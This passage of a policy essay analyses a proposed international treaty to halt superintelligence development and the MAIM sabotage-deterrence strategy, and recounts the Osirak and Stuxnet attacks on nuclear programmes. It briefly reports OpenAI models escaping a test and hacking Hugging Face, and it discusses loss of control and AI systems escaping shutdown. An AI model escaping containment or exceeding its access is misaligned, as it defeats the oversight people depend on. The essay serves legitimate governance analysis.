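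A state that never joined breaks no promise by training a model with 10^24 FLOP, yet the draft applies the same presumption to it as it does to members and allows the same actions against it. Scher and colleagues justify this by the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which they think must cover pre-emptive action because superintelligence would threaten everyone. But a run slightly over the limit might be many steps away from superintelligence, so force against it would be preventive rather than pre-emptive. A similar difficulty arises when a member leaves, because it would remain open to attack even after giving the required year's notice and surrendering or disabling its large clusters, as also required. North Korea left the NPT and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

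The treaty is meant to reduce the need for force by making membership attractive. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while outsiders could buy neither chips nor the machines to make them. This would put great pressure on a country that imports its chips but much less on one with its own chip industry, which is one reason the treaty could not work without China.

### Political support since the draft

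Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their proposed treaty did not exist. That will is still lacking, but in 2026 leading AI companies began to ask for some of the mechanisms the treaty would use.

Anthropic wrote on 4 June, in *When AI builds itself*, that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same terms and be able to check one another. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Because the statement only describes what Anthropic expects to do, it hardly binds Anthropic and does not bind developers that refuse to pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares to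 the public days earlier. Chinese suspicion of American motives would be an obstacle to an agreement even if those motives were good.

Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent competing companies from arranging a pause among themselves. This risk gives them a reason to want the government involved.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option to pause later rather than an immediate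 pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

A first-day copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 by early August. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape its wording. A count quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi) suggests that about a tenth of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

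The statement drew wide support partly because it asks for so little. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that it was "softpedaling" the danger, and said that any bridge would be closed at once if engineers disagreed about its safety in the same way. Thezvi replies that stronger wording would have drawn fewer signatures, which is probably true. Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement in August. It does not oblige developers to do anything, whether or not they signed.

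Amodei's proposal of June 2026 would have legal force if Congress enacted it. Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse the model's deployment, with safeguards against political favouritism. The law would bind American companies, but it would bind Chinese companies only if they operated in the United States.

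The power to block a model would apply to deployment but not to training. Unless the law defined deployment to include internal use, a company could keep running a blocked model internally and use it to build the next one. Amodei accepts that tougher rules may be necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

The Trump administration has already held back models without such a law. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. So the federal government can stop an unwilling American company from releasing a model, at least for a while. But it has no published standard that companies can check in advance to see what would get a model blocked.

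Britain has made the most prominent government proposal. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that humans must always keep control of AI, and *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents this as a principle for all nations to unite behind. Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact". According to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026), the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

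G20 agreements are political promises, so the compact could not compel a developer unless governments passed laws to carry it out. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the effort needs both the US and China to take part. The compact contains no limit on training, but with both countries it could become something like the first stage of MIRI's plan, which begins with a joint declaration.

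### Could members train in secret?

Anthropic says training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and points out that whoever cheats while others pause could take the lead. Rahman estimates that a developer could pass 10^24 FLOP undetected with $1.6 million of hardware. This directly challenges the MIRI draft, because the hypothetical developer keeps each cluster at the draft's limit of 16 H100s.

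The draft by Scher and colleagues does make this illegal, since it counts chips networked to work together as one cluster wherever they are. It also bans research into scattered training, protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum, and would let the technical body lower the limit to eight chips. These measures would not make a small hidden run easy to detect. But a model of that size would be far less dangerous than the ones the treaty is meant to prevent, and by Rahman's figures a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 75,000 H100s. The treaty would be much better at stopping a very large project than at enforcing its own limit.

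### AI that does AI research

The drafters propose the ban on research, and urge an early start, because AI development needs less compute over time. They admit that this approach might fail. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself matched about two years of ordinary progress, and another such idea could arrive with little warning.

A newer difficulty is that AI systems now do much of the research. The draft allows existing models to keep running because, in August 2025, they did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems. Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a human researcher had made a poor choice, and asked its models what they would have done next. Claude, acting as judge, rated the suggestion from the best model of April 2026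 above the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. When the human had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

These systems still depend on people for judgement, but they are much more capable than the assistants the drafters had in mind. Scher and colleagues wrote that once a model can substantially automate AI development, a treaty must control how people run it as well as how they train its successors, and that controlling use would be more invasive. A treaty signed now would probably need such controls. Inspectors would have to know what users were asking the models to do, which is much harder than checking whether a cluster is training a model.

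### Could governments agree in time?

Arms control is slow. The US and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear treaty in 1991. Anthropic notes that earlier verification systems took decades to build and says we don't have that long.

Scher and colleagues propose a sequence of smaller steps. The United States and China would first make a joint declaration and start tracking chips. They would then set up secure lines between officials, exchange confidential lists of data centres and warn each other of large training runs. They would adopt the limits only after testing inspections together. Arms control has usually developed this way, and the early steps would be useful even if the later ones never came. But the proposal sets no dates, and AI companies would keep training larger models throughout the first two stages.

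The drafters reject a pause by the US alone, which they estimate would buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They estimate that a pause by both the US and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years.

### Power and lost benefits

The treaty would create a powerful body that tracks chips, watches researchers and can recommend military strikes, and only the US and China would run it. They could amend the treaty between themselves, without a vote by the other members. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. They write that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research without becoming tyrannies.

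This is a reasonable answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon. It is less persuasive to a government such as Brazil's or India's, which would give Washington and Beijing a say over its data centres in return for protection from a danger it may doubt. The draft allows the council to expand only if both founders agree.

The treaty would also have a large economic cost. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so even a credible rumour of the treaty could do damage. Scher and colleagues would keep today's models in use and allow exceptions to the training limits for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but they accept that people would go without the benefits of more capable general systems, possibly for decades. They think this is worth it to avoid even a 10% chance of extinction. Someone who puts the chance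 at one in ten thousand could agree with all their technical arguments and still oppose the treaty.

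## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the United States and China each let the other know that they would sabotage any attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, and each holds back because it believes the other's threat. At least in its simplest form, MAIM doesn't need an agreement, whereas a treaty works only if both countries sign it. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM in March 2025, in the strategy paper that also recommends nonproliferation against terrorists and pariah states. The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which neither nuclear power could attack the other without being destroyed itself.

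### From a rival's lead to a threat of sabotage

The argument starts from the premise that a government has reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project whether or not it expects the rival to stay in control. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might find a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces. Its promises would not reassure those countries. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful use. If the state lost control of its superintelligence, the system would endanger everyone.

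The danger depends on the size of the lead. A lead of a few months, like the present American one, does not let one country dominate another. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a much larger gap to open through "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research rather than research by people with AI help. If each generation of AI systems designs a better one, a lead of a few months could grow too large for anyone to close.

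The next claim is that sabotage is feasible. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most labs is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself against all of this, but it would have to take time and money from its research. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states will threaten sabotage, and that a government will not start a project it expects to lose.

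Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts numbers on a version of this in which the United States leads and China makes the threats. Delaney thinks it 70% likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone had superintelligence. Given that, there is a 60% chance that China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months. Given both, there is a 60% chance that the US backs down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three happen is

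0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

These are one researcher's guesses. They divide the other 75% of cases into three outcomes: China is not frightened enough (30%), China is frightened but does not cause a serious delay (28%), or China attacks and the US refuses to back down (about 17%). The last is the most likely to become a war. The calculation also leaves out MAIM's best outcome, in which the threat is so convincing that the US never races and China has no need to attack, because Delaney's second step counts only delays that attacks cause.

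### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will threaten each other's AI projects whatever anyone advises, and they recommend that states keep this situation going and make it safer. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the paper blurs this prediction with the recommendation. A commenter who defends Hendrycks and colleagues under that article concedes that the paper could have been clearer. The commenter argues that states can already watch and cripple any project that needs a vast concentration of chips, and that they should agree to keep projects exposed in this way even if new technology makes them easier to protect.

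Governments have not yet behaved as predicted. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a MIRI essay by David Abecassis, who also worked on the treaty draft, asks why nobody had seen threats or sabotage beyond export controls. Mazarr's essay for the think tank RAND, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to be thinking this way. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there. Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

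Political rhetoric is more dramatic than this. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But they think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. MAIM's defenders can fairly answer that the prediction is about the final approach to superintelligence, which has not happened yet, though this means nobody can test the prediction until a mistake would be extremely dangerous.

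The recommendation could be right even if the prediction is wrong. Delaney judges it by comparing three outcomes: MAIM ends in nuclear war, MAIM leads the US and China to slow down together, or China does nothing and the US races ahead. The best course depends on how bad the war would be, how much a slowdown would improve the chance of making superintelligence safe, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

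Suppose someone thinks nuclear war is exactly as bad as losing control of superintelligence, and does not mind whether the future is American or shared. If a slowdown raises the chance of a safe superintelligence from 50% to 80%, MAIM is worth trying as long as the chance of it ending in nuclear war is below 37.5%. At that limit, a 62.5% chance of avoiding war multiplied by an 80% chance of safe superintelligence gives the original 50%. If the slowdown raises the chance only to 55%, the limit falls to about 9%. So two people who agree about the risk of war could disagree about MAIM because one expects safety researchers to achieve much more with the extra time.

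### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible responses from small, secret acts to large, open ones. A state would begin with espionage, to learn what its rival was building. It could then covertly degrade the rival's training runs, mount open cyberattacks, and physically attack data centres. The most extreme response is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's list extends to killing researchers and using nuclear weapons, though Delaney considers each step much less likely than the milder one before it.

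MIRI points out that an escalation ladder, unlike a single drastic threat, gives the target a chance to back down at each step and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough. Small attacks also make the threat of larger ones more believable. But a developer that finds its training run corrupted will look for the spies and tighten its security, so the next attack may have to be more severe to have any effect.

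The paper's stabilising measures are meant to keep an attack on an AI project from turning into a general war. Governments would explain their escalation ladders in advance, so that a rival would not mistake a cyberattack on one data centre for the start of an invasion. They would build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They would also develop ways to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services, including location checks on chips and, later, AI-assisted inspections. They would avoid fortifying their own projects in ways a rival might see as preparation for a bid for dominance.

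Hendrycks and Khoja think these measures could grow into an enforceable agreement. Rivals will not accept a halt unless they can detect and stop cheating, and they will not develop the means to do so without a strong reason, which the fear of sabotage would provide. Threats of sabotage under MAIM might therefore lead to inspections under something like the MIRI treaty.

Delaney notes that anyone who wants MAIM to work should not want American labs to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals must be able to see and disrupt the labs' work. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also want labs to protect their weights from terrorists. A lab could perhaps keep out criminals while remaining open to Chinese intelligence, but a spy who can check on a project can probably steal from it too. The reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article counts stealing weights as sabotage because it narrows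 the gap between rivals. Theft does narrow the gap, but it also gives a second government a dangerous system.

### Stopping a project instead of avenging it

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening punishment, since a country hit by a first strike would still have enough weapons to destroy the attacker. MAIM works mainly by denial, which means convincing a rival that its project will fail.

This difference answers some objections. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable and find that MAIM lacks most of them. The features include a clear red line, visible attacks, a known attacker, and weapons that would survive a first strike and reach their targets. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so it does not matter much whether weapons survive a first strike. It also does not matter whether anyone can trace an act of sabotage,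 since the prospect of losing the project deters either way. But a saboteur still has to know when to act and be able to succeed, and most of the remaining dispute is about those two requirements.

Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Peace lasted during the Cold War because striking first was futile, so a leader who received an ambiguous warning could wait. Under MAIM, states plan to strike first, and one that waits too long may be permanently defeated. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect MAIM to last as long as nuclear deterrence has. They hope it will hold off any bid for dominance for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better.

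The two sides also disagree about who the aggressor is. In an earlier commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, all of RAND, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that states could consider it an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They accept that few people see it this way yet, but expect opinion to change. They compare the idea to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

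That may happen, but for now training a model is ordinary business, unlike bombing a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as pre-emption, but an attack on a training run would usually be preventive, since the danger would not yet be imminent.

### Watching a rival's progress

A government that plans to sabotage a dangerous project has to know that the project is dangerous. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that MAIM relies too much on counting chips, compute and data centres. Better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much, and they are harder to see. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

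Arnold adds that a spy service would have to follow many labs, some spread over several sites. The United States has at least a dozen working on frontier models. China probably has the easier job of spying, because American labs are poorly guarded while Chinese ones have close ties to a state with few limits on its surveillance. Both governments would have reason to hide their progress or lie about it. Each would also struggle to tell whether the other's spies were checking for danger or stealing secrets to win the race.

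A government with poor information might miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. For example, it might see China buying chips for a national cloud service and think that a race to superintelligence had begun. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report of a false alarm in another field. In spring 2026, an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. Judging how close a company is to superintelligence is much harder than finding out what is on a ship.

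Inspections would reduce both errors, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity it cannot see, and it needs inspections to see that activity. MIRI thinks a state might have to threaten targets that have no clear link to dangerous AI, which would be a form of blackmail. A milder approach may be possible, since satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. A state could demand to inspect every site above a certain size, and it would know if a rival refused, even without knowing what work was done inside.

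Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. This is true, but it does not fully answer the objection. A government that has promised to sabotage its rival has to decide whether an uncertain report justifies an attack, while one that only wants to keep up can respond by spending more on its own research.

### Where to draw the line

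Even a government that could see everything its rival did would have to decide when to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch. A developer can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation on its own, is a usable red line because it would clearly justify disruption. They think a rival would have time to respond, since most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence. MIRI thinks a recursion could go too fast for that. Even if it did not, MIRI considers a recursion the latest possible moment to act, with hardly any margin for error. It also expects AI's help to researchers to grow smoothly, with no obvious point at which AI-assisted research becomes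 autonomous.

So far MIRI looks right that AI research is being automated gradually. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, while people still supply much of the judgement. It would be hard to name the month when this arrangement became an intelligence recursion. A company could also keep one engineer to rubber-stamp the AI's proposals so that its research never counted as fully autonomous.

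Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has brought down the US power grid with a cyberattack. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. NATO has never specified what would get one shot down, but Russia is probably more careful than it would be if it knew it could fly anywhere.

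In both examples, though, everyone can see that a city has lost its power or a jet has crossed a border, and only the response is in doubt. With a recursion, the event itself is in doubt, because a developer might cross the line without realising it, or a rival might wrongly believe that it had. Hendrycks and Khoja propose regular talks to clear up such misunderstandings, and say that a state can use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. Talks could establish what each side means by a recursion, but not whether one is under way.

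MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the gathering of large amounts of compute in data centres. Outsiders can observe both, and stopping them early would leave a wide margin of safety. A line this early would also delay many benefits of AI, since the same chips have harmless uses. It would be harder to justify, because a government would be threatening to attack a building full of chips years before anyone could use them to build superintelligence.

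### Whether sabotage would stop the project

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a rival down. Developers monitor training closely and can return to the last good copy of the model if someone interferes. Malicious software that destroys chips would have to spread across different kinds of hardware with different owners, who could cut the power before it reached most of the chips. MIRI also describes war games in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other in secret and both continue more slowly. It knows of none in which sabotage, or even missile strikes, halted AI development, though it admits the sample is small.

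Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja's plan would not require hitting them all, because they want to disrupt the leading project, which depends on very large sites and fragile supply chains. Delaney suggests a subtler method, in which China could plant hidden flaws in an American model, or just claim that it had, and the US might then be afraid to use the model for military purposes.

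Rehman and colleagues object more fundamentally that a state loses its programme whether it obeys the threat or defies it and is sabotaged, so defiance leaves it little worse off. This argument omits an important benefit of obeying, which is protection from the rival's superintelligence if both sides hold back.

The value of that protection determines how effective the sabotage has to be. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the case for racing, which they reject, as a game between two countries. A country gets 4 points if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the other country does.

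Suppose that a country racing alone gets nothing if sabotage succeeds. If sabotage has a chance p of success, racing alone is worth 4 × (1 − p) points on average. This is less than the 3 points for mutual restraint when p is above 25%, so even fairly unreliable sabotage would deter. But if the country's leaders value dominance at 100 points instead of 4, p has to be above 97%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, and the same applies to this extension. Still, the example shows why people who agree about how well sabotage works can disagree about whether it deters.

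MIRI thinks the stakes in Hendrycks and colleagues' own account are closer to the second case, since they describe a contest for permanent dominance. If so, denial is too weak, and a state would also have to threaten punishment by attacking things other than AI projects. That would be far more dangerous. MIRI concedes that governments often dislike gambling, so a high chance of losing an enormous investment might deter them even when the possible prize is huge.

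Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats would help even against a rival determined to race. The rival would have to spend money on protection, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would show everyone what it intended. This claim is more modest and easier to believe than the claim that MAIM prevents a race.

A rival could also bury its data centres, spread training over many sites, or make its networks much harder to break into. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if projects were secure against cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain. Protection would thus leave only the most dangerous responses. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to leave their projects vulnerable, and would treat heavy fortification as evidence of hostile intent.

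By contrast, Mazarr, an analyst at RAND, recommends that the United States hide, disperse, harden and actively defend its AI infrastructure so that no rival could expect to gain from a first strike. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, call for an AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict without holding back American progress.

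The US cannot follow both approaches, because a data centre that can survive a Chinese attack is no longer vulnerable to the sabotage that MAIM relies on. RAND's approach makes more sense if the main danger is war, but it could be worse if the main danger is loss of control, since dispersed infrastructure with plenty of backup would also be harder to shut down if an AI system escaped.

### Racing to finish, and the risk of war

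A threat to stop a project before it is finished gives the developer a reason to finish quickly. Mazarr argues that whoever reached superintelligence before being hit could use it to prevent the attack. The AI Frontiers essay describes how this might make both sides more aggressive, because each would expect to be attacked if it seemed close to superintelligence and would be tempted to attack first.

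Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate of months to years makes a sudden finish less likely. Delaney thinks MAIM would work best if AI improved at a moderate speed, because a rival would notice too late if progress were too fast. If progress were too slow, the leader would never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone, and the rival could keep up by copying or stealing.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to come slowly, through many small advances that arrive sooner in some fields than in others, with discoveries taking years to turn into products and weapons. No single moment would then justify an attack. Mazarr proposes that the US and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, invest enough to avoid falling behind, and prepare their societies for accidents and misuse.

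If the threat of sabotage fails to deter, the country that made it has to carry it out against a country with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war, and if Washington expected that, it would ignore their threat. Delaney adds that Washington has heard many Chinese "final warnings" that came to nothing, so it might also ignore a threat that China meant to carry out.

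Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned that MAIM could result in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. For example, even without MAIM, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' systems.

Both sides have a point, because they are comparing MAIM with different alternatives. Declared escalation ladders and remote data centres are an improvement on a race in which frightened governments have made no preparations. But MAIM looks needlessly dangerous compared with Mazarr's mutual promises not to interfere, unless one country could gain a sudden and decisive lead. If that became likely, though, such promises would be very hard to believe.

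### Would a state sabotage a rival for carelessness?

Unlike export controls, the MAIM argument takes account of how careful a developer is, because it treats loss of control as a threat to every state. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that states which seek an AI monopoly "while risking a loss of control" must expect sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even a country's allies would have good reason to worry if it began a recursion, because AI systems would be designing their successors with very little human oversight.

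Governments are probably more likely to act against a rival that seeks dominance than against one that might lose control of its AI. They have long experience of rivals who want to dominate them, but none of an uncontrolled superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction may underestimate the danger of rogue AI, though they are also less likely to start a war to prevent it. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, American legislators proposed a compulsory emergency "kill switch" for AI systems, but no foreign government is known to have threatened OpenAI's data centres. The absence of known threats is weak evidence because the incident was far less serious than the ones MAIM is meant for, but it was a very public sign of inadequate safeguards.

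Carelessness is also harder to detect than ambition. Satellite images can show that a data centre has doubled in size, but not whether the company tests its models properly or ignores its safety staff. A rival that could not tell careful developers from reckless ones would have to threaten every project above a certain level, so careful developers would be in as much danger as reckless ones.

Inspections might change this. A developer could avoid attack if it could prove that people understood and approved each important step in its research. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly hope to encourage developers to use safer methods by tying the most severe threats to the riskiest ones.

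Without inspections, the threat of sabotage could make a developer more reckless. Every month spent testing an unfinished system would be another month in which someone might attack, and money for guards and backup sites might come from the safety budget. Some kinds of sabotage could also be dangerous in themselves. Cutting off the power would be safer than tampering with a model's training, which, if the developer did not notice, might produce a working system with aims that neither side intended.

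Allies such as Britain and Japan have their own reasons to fear a careless American project, but they would find it difficult to threaten one because they depend on the United States for their defence. They are much more likely to complain in private than to sabotage a data centre.

### Reaching a developer at home

A Chinese threat would affect an American company mainly through the American government. That government would have to find out what the company was doing, believe that China would attack, and decide to stop the company rather than defend it. It would also need the legal power to stop the company. MIRI worries that a government might let its companies carry on because it feared that any interference would make it lose the race. Wildeford and Delaney add that opponents could portray a negotiated settlement as giving in to blackmail, even if it was in America's interest.

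The company and its investors might also respond to the threat directly, since the company would lose its data centres in an attack. But a company that believed its system was safe and nearly finished might expect the armed forces to protect it, and let everyone else bear the risk of war.

MAIM gives Washington no new means of stopping a reckless American company, since Washington does not need to sabotage a domestic data centre if it can send officials to switch it off. But a Chinese threat of sabotage could give Washington a motive to act. A president unmoved by warnings about loss of control might still respond to a warning that China was prepared to attack targets on American soil. Delaney suggests that the government could then present a slowdown as its own decision, taken for safety reasons, which would be easier to defend politically.

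But this motive depends on China being afraid. If Chinese leaders thought they could keep up by copying American models or stealing their weights, they would have little reason to threaten anyone, and the American company could remain as reckless as before.

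## Attacks on nuclear programmes: Osirak, Stuxnet and Iran

No government is known to have sabotaged a rival's AI project because it feared what the project might produce. Governments have attacked nuclear programmes for that reason several times, and people who propose threats like those in MAIM rely on the results. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The Stuxnet computer worm broke Iranian centrifuges in 2009 or 2010. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and started a longer war with Iran in February 2026.

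An atomic bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or highly enriched uranium. About 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants use fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges to raise that share to 4% or 5% for power stations and about 90% for weapons.

### Osirak, 1981

Israel had reason to worry about the Osirak reactor. In 1975, Saddam Hussein said publicly that buying it from France was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. Israel tried diplomacy and press leaks, then blew up reactor parts in France and probably killed three scientists who worked on the project.

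Bennett Ramberg, in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, describes the Israeli cabinet's October 1980 debate over an air strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. The deputy prime minister and the head of military intelligence were among those who questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb. Prime Minister Menachem Begin overrode them. He wanted to attack before the reactor started up, because bombing a working reactor could spread radioactive material. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes.

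Even the most compact bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. Reiter reports that Israel expected the reactor to produce 8 kilograms a year, France 4, Iraq 2 and the CIA 1. At those rates Iraq would have needed between seven months and five years to make enough for one bomb. It would also have had to avoid detection. French technicians worked at the site every day, and diverting that much plutonium would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods. France could also have stopped supplying fuel.

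After the raid, Saddam released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist from prison and ordered a secret weapons programme. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while it worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. By 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000 more, and later estimates suggested it would have had its first bomb between 1993 and 1995. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the American-led bombing of 1991 missed much of the hidden programme, and international inspectors had to find and destroy the rest.

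### Did the raid delay an Iraqi bomb?

Israel claimed that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by at least a decade, and former prime minister Ehud Barak put the delay at up to 15 years. Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defence of the raid the best scholarly one. Tamsett argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which it never mastered. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) add in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid.

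Reiter thinks the raid did not substantially delay an Iraqi bomb and may have brought it closer. Tamsett assumes the reactor could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, about three times Israel's estimate. Reiter also points out that in 1991 Iraq had still not solved several problems of bomb design, which would have delayed a bomb whichever material Iraq used.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* draws on newer Iraqi sources and finds that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also pushed Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb a decade later.

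Much of the dispute is about what Saddam would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. Reiter's own account includes a claim that Saddam ordered scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, which would mean that he wanted one before the raid. But that claim comes from a defector whom several people accuse of exaggerating. The physicist's return to work within three months of the raid is better evidence that the attack at least made the effort larger and better organised. Forty-five years later, estimates of the raid's effect still range from a 15-year delay to an acceleration of the programme.

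Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected Syrian reactor at al-Kibar is easier to call a success. Ramberg suggests that such a strike can end a programme when the target lacks the scientists to rebuild it.

### Stuxnet

Researchers and journalists widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. Whoever wrote it knew a great deal about the enrichment plant at Natanz, since the worm seems to have been made for the equipment there.

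In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) inferred the damage from the machines that Iran replaced. Iran replaced about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. That model often broke anyway, so Stuxnet may not have caused every failure. In a later analysis quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Albright and colleagues concluded that the attack had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2011) puts that stock at 2,152 kilograms by the end of October 2010, some 250 kilograms more than in August.

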